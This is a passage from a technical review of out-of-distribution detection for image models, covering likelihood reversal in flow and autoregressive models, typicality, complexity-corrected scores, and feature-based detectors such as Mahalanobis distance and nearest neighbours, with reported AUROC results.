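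The reversal also appeared in a PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it, and in a variational autoencoder, which describes images through a smaller set of hidden variables. A Glow model trained on ImageNet assigned higher density to SVHN images than to ImageNet images, and did the same for CIFAR-10 by a smaller margin. The effect is not symmetric, since a Glow model trained on SVHN did not assign higher density to CIFAR-10 images.

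Nalisnick and colleagues tried several ways to remove the reversal. Stopping the training early would not have helped, since SVHN scored higher at every stage. Averaging the likelihoods of five models with different random starting weights did not help either. When they looked at the formula's two factors separately, the Gaussian factor was slightly lower for SVHN, as one would hope, but the volume term was higher and outweighed it. So they built a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image, and SVHN still scored higher.

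### Smaller variance and simpler pictures

Their own explanation starts from the spread of pixel values. The average SVHN image is close to the average CIFAR-10 image, but SVHN pixels vary less around it. Let $q$ be the distribution of SVHN, $p^*$ that of CIFAR-10, and $x_0$ their common mean. A quadratic approximation of $\log p$ around $x_0$ gives

$$E_q[\log p(x)]-E_{p^*}[\log p(x)]\approx\tfrac12\operatorname{Tr}\!\left[\nabla^2\log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_{p^*})\right],$$

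where the $\Sigma$ are covariance matrices. The terms with the first derivative cancel because the means are equal. If the log density curves downwards from $x_0$, data with less variance stay nearer the top and get a higher average. For the constant-volume Glow, the right-hand side becomes

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(12.3\,\alpha_1^2+6.5\,\alpha_2^2+14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right).$$

The three numbers are how much the variance of CIFAR-10 exceeds that of SVHN in each colour channel, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the Gaussian, and the $\alpha$ depend on the network's weights. Squares can't be negative, so the formula favours SVHN whatever the weights are. This would explain why averaging five models changed nothing.

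Nalisnick and colleagues also tested the explanation by moving all pixel values towards mid-grey, which shrinks the variance and should raise the likelihood if the explanation is right. The likelihood rose for both CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

Variance per pixel doesn't fully explain the scores, however. Serrà and colleagues made one set of images in which every pixel value is random, and another in which each image has a single random colour. Any given pixel has the same mean and variance in both sets. Yet a PixelCNN++ model (an improved PixelCNN) trained on CIFAR-10 gave the constant images 0.25 bits per dimension on average and the random ones 8.22. The formula above covers only constant-volume flows, but an ordinary Glow model also gave the constant images fewer bits per dimension. The two sets differ in how the pixels within an image relate to one another, which the formula doesn't include.

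Serrà and colleagues attribute the reversal to the complexity of the image instead. They measure complexity by $L(x)$, the size of the image after lossless compression, in bits per dimension. Across a dozen image sets, the correlation between $L$ and the log-likelihood under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 was between −0.90 and −0.94, depending on the compressor. Using PNG file size to tell SVHN from CIFAR-10 gave an AUROC of 0.077, about as bad as the 0.083 from Glow's likelihood. For these two sets, the likelihood therefore gave a detector little more information than the file size did.

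A likely reason is that these models mostly learn how a pixel relates to its close neighbours. According to Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, Kirichenko and colleagues argued in 2020 that flows learn generic image features, which dominate the likelihood. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, tested a similar idea directly with PixelCNN models. They trained one model that could use all earlier pixels and another that could use only those within three pixels in each direction.

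| Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on | Full model (BPD) | Local model (BPD) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| CelebA (faces) | 3.33 | 3.35 |

Modelling the larger context reduces the code length on CIFAR-10 by 0.13 bits per dimension, or about 400 of the nearly 10,000 bits per image, but gives no reduction on SVHN. Images drawn from the local model have plausible texture but show no recognisable object, so whatever makes a picture a horse or a truck affects only a small part of the likelihood. This fits the complexity result, because a model that has learned that pixels usually resemble their neighbours will assign a higher likelihood to a smooth house number than to a photograph with fur and leaves in it.

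### Regions with high density and almost no probability

None of this explains why a model that assigns such high density to house numbers never generates one. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, point out that samples from the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 do not look like the house numbers in SVHN. The all-black image has the highest density of any input they tried on their FashionMNIST model, but the model never generates it either.

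A Gaussian behaves in the same way. The density of a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions is

$$p(x)=(2\pi)^{-d/2}e^{-\lVert x\rVert^2/2}.$$

The exponential equals 1 at the mean and $e^{-d/2}$ in the shell of radius $\sqrt d$ that holds nearly all samples. The density is therefore $e^{d/2}$ times higher at the mean than at a typical sample, a factor of about $10^{667}$ for $d=3{,}072$. Yet fewer than one sample in $10^{424}$ falls within half the shell's radius of the mean, because that region has so little volume.

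The typical set makes this precise. It contains the points whose log density is close to the average log density of samples. With entropy $H=-E[\log p(X)]$ and a small tolerance $\epsilon$, a batch of $N$ points is typical if

$$\left|-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\log p(x_n)-H\right|\le\epsilon.$$

For one point and a standard Gaussian, this condition becomes $\tfrac12\left|d-\lVert x\rVert^2\right|\le\epsilon$, which defines a shell around radius $\sqrt d$. On this account, a detector should flag an image if its density is either too high or too low.

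In the constant-volume Glow, where density depends only on the Gaussian factor, house numbers (SVHN) sit near the centre of the flow's Gaussian. In the ordinary Glow, the Gaussian factor is lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, so house numbers lie slightly farther from the centre, and their high density comes from the volume term. The typical set still applies in the space of images, but the picture of a shell with an empty middle does not describe what happens inside the ordinary Glow.

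An article by appliedAI TransferLab points out that a small ball at the centre of the Gaussian contains more probability than a ball of the same size in the shell. The centre looks odd only if we compare points by their distance from it, because few points lie that close.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem explain the reversal with the entropy of the two data sets. If images come from a distribution $Q$ and the model is $P_\theta$, the average log-likelihood is

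$$E_{Q}[\log p_\theta(x)]=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta)-H[Q].$$

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the model fits $Q$, which is close to what a detector needs. The second, the entropy of $Q$, measures how varied $Q$ is and does not depend on the model. A simple data set with low enough entropy can therefore get a high likelihood from a model that fits it badly.

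Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did no experiments to compare the sizes of the two terms, but the Glow figures give a rough idea. For house numbers, the model trained on SVHN uses 2.057 bits per dimension and the one trained on CIFAR-10 uses 2.389. The second model therefore uses about 1,020 more bits per house number, so it does fit them worse. But photographs take many more bits to encode than house numbers, even when each model is tested on the kind of image it was trained on. That difference is about 4,320 bits per image, more than four times as large.

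By the same figures, a model can produce the reversal while putting very little probability on house numbers. Suppose a mixture draws from a good CIFAR-10 model with probability $1-w$ and from the SVHN model with probability $w$. The density it gives a house number is at least $w$ times the density from the SVHN model, so encoding the image takes at most $\log_2(1/w)$ more bits than under the SVHN model. The mixture can use 1,020 extra bits and still reach 2.389 bits per dimension, so $w$ can be as small as $2^{-1020}$, or about $10^{-307}$. Such a model would never generate a house number in practice, and no test on CIFAR-10 images could tell it from a model with $w=0$.

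Kamkari and colleagues brought intrinsic dimension into the debate in 2024, and it gives much the same explanation as entropy and compressed size. Images that vary in few directions occupy very little volume, so a tiny amount of probability gives them a high density. Constant-colour images, the extreme case, vary in only three of 3,072 directions. There are $256^3$ of them, so 24 bits are enough to identify one. Intrinsic dimension, entropy and compressed size are different quantities, but all three tend to be low for simple images, and the evidence on house numbers does little to distinguish them. One practical difference is that entropy is a property of a whole data set, whereas a defender can measure the compressed size of a single image.

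According to Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's summary, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath argued in 2021 that the most likely cause of the reversal is a model that fits its training distribution imperfectly. They objected that the typical-set account requires the training distribution to have some density where unfamiliar images lie, and they assumed it has none there. If the process that produced CIFAR-10 could not produce a house number, a perfect model would give every house number a density of zero, and the reversal would have to be an estimation error.

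The disagreement depends on whether the two kinds of image really have no overlap. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, doubt this, because even slight Gaussian noise in the images makes both densities positive everywhere. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that poor fit may be part of the problem, and the mixture example suggests that the two sides are closer than they seem. A misplaced probability of $10^{-307}$ is an estimation error if the true value is zero, but low entropy turns an error of that size into a high density. Collecting more photographs can't realistically remove errors that small, so training a better model on the same data may not solve the problem even if Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath are right about the cause.

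### A change of coordinates can reorder the densities

Le Lan and Dinh go further and argue that even a perfect density model of low-dimensional data can fail to detect anomalies, because density depends on the units used to record the data.

Suppose a sensor measures a single number, the light intensity $x$, and normal intensities have density $e^{-x}$ for $x>0$. A second sensor records the logarithm, $z=\ln x$, as photographers do when they count in stops. Either reading determines the other, so both contain the same information. The density of $z$ is $x e^{-x}$, because the change-of-variables formula divides the density of $x$ by the slope of the logarithm, $1/x$.

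| Intensity $x$ | Density of $x$ | Density of $\ln x$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

A detector that flags densities below 0.1 would flag the bright reading with the first sensor and the dim one with the second. It uses the true density in both cases, so better density estimation cannot show which result is right.

The construction works in general. For a one-dimensional density $p$ and any positive score $s$ that stays above some minimum, define

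$$f(x)=\int_0^x\frac{p(t)}{s(t)}\,dt.$$

The slope of $f$ is $p(x)/s(x)$, and dividing $p(x)$ by this slope gives a density of $s(x)$ in the new coordinate. One can therefore choose the densities first and then find coordinates that produce them. With $s=1$, every point has the same density, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can flag anything. In an image, only one coordinate needs to be transformed this way.

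Keeping the overall distribution fixed does not help either. In two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh construct a map that leaves the distribution unchanged but swaps the densities of a chosen normal point and a chosen anomaly. The map spreads the data evenly, rotates a small region until the two points have swapped places, and then undoes the spreading. Training a flow to produce a standard Gaussian therefore does not guarantee that anomalies will land where the Gaussian has low density.

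The same paper gives an example with 15,625 pixels. Nearly all are some shade of near-black, about one in a thousand is white, and about one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. The white pixels stand out to the eye, but they fall within such a tiny range of colours that their density equals that of the dark pixels, so a density threshold flags only the grey ones. Flagging the grey pixels is defensible because they are the rarest, but the example still shows that people judge a white pixel by how different it looks, which the density doesn't measure. Real images go through similar transformations when a camera adjusts its contrast or software shrinks the picture, and nobody designs these steps to suit a density detector.

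From this Le Lan and Dinh derive a principle that, given unlimited data, an anomaly detector's result should not depend on any continuous, invertible change of coordinates. In its article, appliedAI TransferLab accepts the mathematics but considers the principle too strong, as did the reviewers who rejected the paper when it was first submitted to a conference. An invertible map can turn almost any distribution into a uniform one. A detector that must ignore such maps has to treat very different sets of normal data alike, so it cannot learn from them where the anomalies are. On this view, a detector has to assume that its coordinates are meaningful. According to the article, density scoring usually also assumes that anomalies mostly lie apart from normal data, are rare, and do not cluster.

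Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derive a condition under which density is the best possible score. If anomalies have density $p_{\text{out}}$ and normal inputs $p_{\text{in}}$, a classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, says that ranking inputs by

$$r(x)=\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

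gives the highest detection rate at every false positive rate. If $p_{\text{out}}$ is constant, this is the same as ranking by low $p_{\text{in}}$. So Bishop's rule is optimal when anomalies spread evenly over the space.

This does not contradict Le Lan and Dinh, because anomalies that are evenly spread in one set of coordinates are not evenly spread in another. In pixel coordinates, evenly spread anomalies look like television static. Low likelihood detects static well, with an AUROC of 1.000 on the random images tested by Serrà and colleagues. Images of house numbers, however, are far from evenly spread over all possible images.

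### Repairs and where they fail

The typicality test flags a batch of images that falls outside the typical set. Nalisnick and colleagues estimate $H$ by the average negative log-likelihood of the training images. They then draw many batches from held-out normal images and set $\epsilon$ so that about 1% of those batches exceed it. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and 100% of batches of ten. An ordinary t-test on the likelihoods did about as well.

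The test fails when unfamiliar images have ordinary likelihoods. With Glow trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, the likelihoods of CIFAR-10 images peaked at almost the same value as those of faces, so no likelihood threshold could separate the two, even in large batches. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of batches of 150 images from CIFAR-100, a related set with 100 kinds of object. Needing batches is also a drawback, because an input filter has to decide on one image at a time, and unfamiliar images rarely arrive in groups of the same kind.

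Serrà and colleagues correct for complexity instead, by subtracting the compressed size of the image from its cost under the model:

$$S(x)=-\log_2 p(x)-L(x),$$

with both terms in bits per dimension. A high score means that the model needs many bits for an image that a general-purpose compressor handles cheaply. The score works on single images and needs no tuning. The table shows its AUROC for a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, with the compressor FLIF. The middle column is a single-image version of the typicality test, the distance of the log-likelihood from its average.

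| Unfamiliar images | Low likelihood | Distance from average likelihood | Complexity-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | 0.024 | 0.963 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.845 | 0.950 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.689 | 0.931 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.458 | 0.863 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.576 | 0.736 |

The correction improves the result in every row, but the last figure, 0.736, overstates the improvement. Serrà and colleagues compare unfamiliar images with the model's training images, and even held-out CIFAR-10 images get an AUROC of 0.618 in that comparison. Part of the 0.736 may therefore reflect only that the model had not trained on those particular images. With PixelCNN++ in place of Glow, the figure for CIFAR-100 falls to 0.535, close to chance.

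Results also depend on the compressor. For a Glow model trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST digits, the AUROC is 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000. The paper's tables give two different AUROCs for SVHN with PNG, 0.950 and 0.787. Someone using this method would have to choose the compressor without knowing which anomalies will appear.

The corrected score is an example of a likelihood ratio. In general such a score compares the model with a reference density $r$ that describes images more broadly,

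$$\log\frac{p(x)}{r(x)},$$

and flags images for which it is low. For Serrà and colleagues the compressor plays the part of $r$. Ren and colleagues, in 2019, trained a second model on randomly perturbed copies of the normal images, so that it would learn the background but not the objects. They reported an AUROC of 0.912 for SVHN, though the method has two settings that someone must choose. Zhang and colleagues use their local model as $r$. In their table above, the full model improves on the local one by 0.13 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10, 0.02 for faces and nothing for SVHN. On average, then, the ratio favours CIFAR-10 over SVHN by about 400 bits, where the plain likelihood favours SVHN by about 3,000.

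Ratios avoid two of the problems described so far. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show that the entropy also cancels on average. For images from a distribution $Q$, a model $P_\theta$ and a reference $R$,

$$E_Q\!\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{r(x)}\right]=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,R)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta).$$

The formula also shows how a ratio can fail. If the reference fits some anomalies worse than the model does, the difference is positive and they may look normal. If the model fits the anomalies nearly as well as its own training data, as can happen with CIFAR-100, there is little difference to detect. The defender's choice of reference is a guess about the anomalies. Plain density scoring also involves a guess, since it uses a uniform reference, and Le Lan and Dinh prefer a ratio partly because it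 makes the guess explicit. According to them, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath reached a similar conclusion by proving that no test does better than chance against an unspecified distribution of outliers.

Some of the best published results need independent confirmation. Choi and colleagues scored images with an ensemble of models and reported a perfect 1.000 for SVHN, but Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce the method's performance.

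### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images step by step, have largely replaced flows as image generators. They can also be used to compute a density. A differential equation derived from the model maps each input deterministically to a point in a Gaussian distribution. This mapping is invertible, so the change-of-variables formula gives the input's density, as it does for flows, up to numerical error.

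In pixel space, a diffusion model's likelihoods still depend on the complexity of the image. Järve and colleagues describe work by Goodier and Campbell, who had to correct for this. Other researchers use a diffusion model without using its density. Graham and colleagues add noise to an image and measure how well the model restores it. Heng and colleagues measure how fast the path from an image to Gaussian noise changes and how sharply it bends.

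Järve and colleagues modeled the density of image features instead of pixels. They used a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 to compute a feature vector for each image, then trained a diffusion model on these vectors. They tried both the full density and the Gaussian factor alone as scores, and compared them with the distance to nearby training examples in the same feature space.

| Normal data and unfamiliar images | Full density (AUROC) | Gaussian factor only | Nearest neighbours |
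|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, with SVHN | 0.933 | 0.939 | 0.927 |
| CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 | 0.865 | 0.885 | 0.897 |
| ImageNet-200, with near sets | 0.522 | 0.591 | 0.816 |
| ImageNet-200, with far sets | 0.638 | 0.711 | 0.932 |

The reversal no longer occurs for SVHN, and CIFAR-100 is much easier to detect than it was from pixels. The Gaussian factor does slightly better without the volume term, which caused the problem in the Glow experiment.

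On ImageNet-200, which has 200 classes, the diffusion model's density is nearly useless for detecting outliers that resemble the training data. Järve and colleagues suspect that the model was too small for so many classes. A Gaussian fitted to the same feature vectors did better, with an AUROC of 0.709 on the near sets and 0.772 on the far ones. It took under a minute to fit on a laptop processor, while the diffusion model took almost 19 hours on a graphics card. On CIFAR-10, the diffusion density works well, but a nearest-neighbour method does about as well without a density model. Most of the improvement over pixel densities therefore seems to come from the feature vectors.

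## Scoring an image by learned features

In a density model fitted to pixels, texture accounts for most of the likelihood and the object in the picture for very little. A classifier has a different bias, because its training rewards only the correct label. It passes an image through a chain of layers, and the last layer before the output produces the feature vector $z=\phi(x)$. This has 1,024 numbers in SwinV2-B and 2,048 in ResNet-101, two common networks. A final step computes one number per class, the logit $f_c(x)$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

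$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

An anomaly score can use the probabilities, the logits or the feature vector.

### What a classifier keeps and what it discards

A truck is still a truck when it moves ten pixels to the left or the light changes, so a good classifier learns features that change little in these cases. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, suggest that this is why detectors use features instead of the images themselves. Much of the variation between images is unrelated to whether an image is an anomaly and causes false alarms, and features leave out a lot of it. In the earlier example of one shifted coordinate among 3,072, this would mean dropping irrelevant dimensions.

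But the network can also discard the signal. Let $Y$ be 1 for an anomaly and 0 for a normal image. The network computes the features $Z$ from the image $X$ alone, so the data processing inequality of information theory applies:

$$I(Y;Z)\le I(Y;X),$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one variable reveals about another. If an anomaly differs from normal images only in something the network discards, no score computed from $z$ can detect it.

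Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, since nothing in the task required the network to tell them apart. A distance in feature space detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. A traffic-sign classifier that has learned to ignore dirt and scratches may likewise produce features that barely help a detector notice a small sticker. An attacker can also search for anomalies that the features miss.

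### Four scores

The four main scores are below, written so that a higher value means a more unusual image.

| Score | Formula | Introduced by |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | $1-\max_c p(c\mid x)$ | Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016 |
| Energy | $-\log\sum_c e^{f_c(x)}$ | Liu and colleagues, 2020 |
| Mahalanobis distance | $\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$ | Lee and colleagues, 2018 |
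| Distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour | $\lVert \hat z-\hat z_{(k)}\rVert$, with $\hat z=z/\lVert z\rVert$ | Sun and colleagues, 2022 |

MSP flags images that the classifier is unsure how to label. It needs no fitting, and Li and colleagues note that it remains highly competitive on difficult benchmarks. Energy also uses the overall size of the logits, which the softmax function removes. With three classes, the logits (10, 0, 0) and (2, −8, −8) give the same probabilities, with a maximum of 0.9999, but their energies are about −10 and −2. The second image has a lower logit for every class, so it counts as more unusual.

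The Mahalanobis distance compares $z$ with the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and keeps the smallest result. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how normal features spread around their class average. If $u_j$ are its principal directions and $\lambda_j$ the variances along them, the distance to class $c$ is

$$\sum_j \frac{\left(u_j^\top(z-\mu_c)\right)^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

A small deviation therefore counts heavily in a direction where normal images hardly vary. The same rescaling helped in the earlier example with 20 high-variance directions. The nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of the data. It scales every feature vector to length 1 and measures the distance from the test image to its $k$-th closest training image.

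### Estimating a covariance from too few images

The Mahalanobis distance requires a good estimate of $\Sigma$, which is hard to get in many dimensions. For 2,048 features, the matrix has $2{,}048\times2{,}049/2$, or about 2.1 million, distinct entries. Suppose a defender estimates it from 1,000 images of one class. Once the average is subtracted, the 1,000 feature vectors sum to zero, so they span at most 999 directions. The estimated variance is zero in the other 1,049 or more, and the distance is undefined because it divides by these variances.

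With more images than features, the inverse of the estimated covariance matrix exists but can still be inaccurate. Let $\gamma=d/n$ be the ratio of features to images. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, the estimated variances range from about $(1-\sqrt\gamma)^2$ to $(1+\sqrt\gamma)^2$. For 2,000 features and 5,000 images, the range is 0.14 to 2.7. Directions whose variance is greatly underestimated then dominate the distance.

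For Gaussian data, random matrix theory shows how much estimating the covariance weakens detection. The average squared distance from the training mean is $d$ for the training images and about $d/(1-\gamma)$ for new normal images. The gap between the scores of normal images and anomalies, relative to the spread of the scores, is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\gamma}$. The table applies these results to 2,000 features and an anomaly that a detector using the exact covariance would detect with an AUROC of 0.90.

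| Images | Typical distance, training images | Typical distance, new normal images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,100 | 44.7 | about 205 | 0.61 |
| 5,000 | 44.7 | 57.7 | 0.84 |
| 20,000 | 44.7 | 47.1 | 0.89 |

A threshold set on the training images would flag practically every new image in the first two rows, and most in the third.

Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc observed the effect in simulations in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance* (2022). With 2,000 features and 5,000 images, they concluded that the method would recognise anomalies only beyond a distance of about 62. With 20,000 images, the limit fell to 50. They also simulated two classes of normal data that shared a covariance matrix, and compared the Mahalanobis distance with the local density score LOF. With 1,000 points per class, there were as many points as dimensions, and the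 Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of about 0.5, while LOF exceeded 0.8. With 10,000 points per class, the gap was smaller. The formula predicts this collapse, because $\sqrt{1-\gamma}$ approaches zero as the number of points falls towards the number of dimensions.

The next experiments used real networks. One was a ResNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10, with 5,000 images per class, and the other was a DenseNet-169 trained on CIFAR-100, with 1,664 features and only 500 images per class. The table gives the AUROC of each score.

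| Normal and unfamiliar images | Plain distance | Each feature scaled separately | Shared covariance | Covariance per class | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.930 | 0.866 | 0.911 | 0.893 | 0.930 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.874 | 0.863 | 0.782 | 0.859 | 0.872 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.752 | 0.859 | 0.818 | 0.813 | 0.835 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.733 | 0.698 | 0.657 | 0.694 | 0.734 |

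No score is best in every test. The score that uses a shared covariance does worst at distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. Too little data can't fully explain this, because the covariance is estimated from 50,000 images for about 2,000 features and should be fairly accurate.

### Pooling, shrinking and normalising

Sharing one covariance matrix among all classes makes up for the shortage of data. For the ResNet-101, Maciejewski and colleagues measured the difference between training and test distances with a t-statistic, which fell from 40 with separate matrices to 9 with a shared one. But a shared matrix assumes that features vary in the same way in every class. Scaling each feature separately requires only 2,048 variances, but ignores how features vary together.

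Shrinkage keeps the full matrix but mixes it with a simple one:

$$\Sigma_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\hat\Sigma+\alpha\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}\hat\Sigma}{d}\,I.$$

The second term gives every direction the average variance. With $\alpha=0.1$, the 1,049 directions that had an estimated variance of zero get a tenth of the average, so the inverse exists. A formula by Ledoit and Wolf chooses $\alpha$ from the data. Balachandran (2026) uses this estimator in *Decodable but Not Detectable* and notes that it does not fully solve the problem of anomalies that differ mainly in directions where normal images vary a lot. The Mahalanobis distance gives these directions little weight even if the estimate is perfect.

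Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, looked at whether features follow the assumed Gaussian at all. They started from a puzzle. A SwinV2-B network classifies ImageNet with 87.1% accuracy, and a particular vision transformer (ViT), another kind of network, with 84.5%. Yet with a threshold that flags 5% of normal images, the Mahalanobis distance missed 58.2% of unfamiliar images with SwinV2-B and only 31.3% with the ViT. (Papers call this miss rate FPR95, because they count normal images as the positives.)

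The difference came from the lengths of the feature vectors. If the features of a class were Gaussian, nearly all would have about the same length, $\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma+\lVert\mu\rVert^2}$, for the same reason that Gaussian points lie in a thin shell. This was roughly true in the ViT, but in SwinV2-B the lengths varied far more, both within and between classes. Long vectors got high anomaly scores whether or not the image was unfamiliar. Images with short vectors were scored as normal, including plain black or single-colour images, which activate the network weakly.

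Mahalanobis++ first divides each feature vector by its length. With this change, a measure of how much the classes' variances differ from the shared ones fell from 0.26 to 0.12 for SwinV2-B and stayed at 0.05 for the ViT, where it was already low. Müller and Hein report consistent improvements across 44 ImageNet networks. With ConvNeXtV2-L, the miss rate on NINCO, a hand-checked set of objects outside ImageNet's classes, was 18.4%. Normalising does not make up for having too few images, so a defender with 1,000 images and 2,048 features still has to pool data across classes or shrink the covariance estimate.

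### Training on sample outliers

A defender who has examples of anomalies can train the network to be unsure about them. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed this in 2018 under the name outlier exposure. The training loss is

$$\mathcal L=E_{\text{normal}}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]+\alpha\,E_{\text{outlier}}\big[\ell(f(x'),u)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the usual classification loss and $u$ gives equal probability to every class. With ten classes, the network learns to answer 10% for each when it sees an outlier, so that a score such as MSP flags it.

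This assumes that future anomalies will resemble the sample, at least in the features that set it apart from normal images. Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, with other photographs as outliers. Detection improved on most unfamiliar test sets but not on MNIST digits, probably because digits look so different from photographs. The network also became less accurate on its own classes. On familiar objects with added noise or from other collections, its accuracy was more than 10% worse than an ordinary network's, which is a serious drawback for a system that should keep working in fog.

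Adding an extra "anything else" class has the same limit. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It recognised bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as outliers, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Like the reference density in a likelihood ratio, the outlier sample is a guess about what inputs the network will receive. An attacker can choose inputs unlike that sample.

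### Large pretrained encoders

Another way to keep features that matter for unknown anomalies is to take them from a network trained on far more than the normal data. A network used only for its features is called an encoder. In 2021, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan argued that good detection of near anomalies depends on fine-tuning all the weights of a large pretrained vision transformer on labeled data from the normal classes.

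In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) tested whether newer encoders still need this. They used DINOv3, which learns from images without labels, and left its weights unchanged. They fitted a single Gaussian to the features of all normal images and scored each new image by its Mahalanobis distance from the Gaussian's centre. The table shows the AUROC for three encoder sizes. CIFAR-100, SSB-hard and NINCO count as near anomalies.

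| Normal and unfamiliar images | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.864 | 0.923 | 0.970 |
| ImageNet-200, SSB-hard | 0.714 | 0.795 | 0.865 |
| ImageNet-200, NINCO | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.908 |

Models of every size now easily detect house numbers, which the pixel densities failed to detect. The gains from larger models are on near anomalies such as CIFAR-100, where the complexity-corrected pixel density reached only 0.736. Barkley and colleagues also tested the reverse, with CIFAR-100 as normal and CIFAR-10 as unfamiliar. A small diffusion model trained on the features scored 0.943, close to the fine-tuned networks of 2021.

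An AUROC of 0.865 still leaves many errors. If the scores of both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that flags 5% of normal images would miss about half of the anomalies. Li and colleagues measured such miss rates directly for an older encoder, the largest version of DINOv2, on ImageNet-OOD, a set of objects close to ImageNet's classes. The best of four scores based on logits or probabilities missed 45% of these images. MSP missed 56% with DINOv2 and 77% with an ordinary ResNet-50.

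Encoders trained on both pictures and text, such as CLIP, can compare an image with words. A detector can use CLIP to check whether an image fits the names of the normal classes better than a long list of other words. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.938 for this method, with ImageNet as normal and four image sets covering plants and animals, scenes, and textures as unfamiliar. The average miss rate was 27%, but it ranged from 2% on the plants and animals to 43% on the textures. The word list is another guess about the anomalies, since the average miss rate rose to 43% with a different list.

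Some of the progress may come from encoders already trained on images of the "unfamiliar" objects. Li and colleagues found that AUROC on ImageNet-OOD jumped suddenly for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which those test images come. A collection of internet photographs probably also contains most of the objects in public test sets. Objects absent from both the encoder's training data and the normal data could be harder to detect than these figures suggest.

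### Whether these scores answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues think these methods measure the wrong thing, so the problem is not only poor features or badly chosen scores. A detector should estimate whether an input comes from a different distribution. Feature distances instead measure how far the input's features are from those of the training images, and MSP and energy measure roughly how confident the classifier is about the label. A normal image can have unusual features or be hard to classify, and an anomaly can have features close to those of the training images or be classified confidently.

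Li and colleagues show that confidence scores can both flag normal images as outliers and miss real outliers. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects that could each supply the label, so a good classifier should be unsure about them. When only these photographs were used as the normal images, the AUROC for detecting ImageNet-OOD was around 0.6. A network trained on ImageNet was also as confident about striped textures as about its own classes, and its scores detected the textures no better than chance. Ensembles of networks do not solve the problem, because they also measure uncertainty about the label. This uncertainty shrinks as the normal training data grow, even though unfamiliar objects remain just as possible.

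For feature distances, they tried to separate two causes of error. They first trained a linear classifier on the features of both normal and unfamiliar images. This "oracle" indicates how much information the features contain, though no real detector has access to the unfamiliar images. They attribute its errors to features that do not distinguish the two groups. They then restricted the Mahalanobis distance to the 32, 64, 128 or 256 principal directions that worked best against the particular anomalies. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average across four ImageNet networks and, for the two ViTs, closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle.

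Irrelevant dimensions therefore remain a problem inside feature space, and the defender can't simply remove them in advance. In one of the ViTs, the directions that worked best for detecting ImageNet-OOD images worsened detection of textures and of plants and animals.

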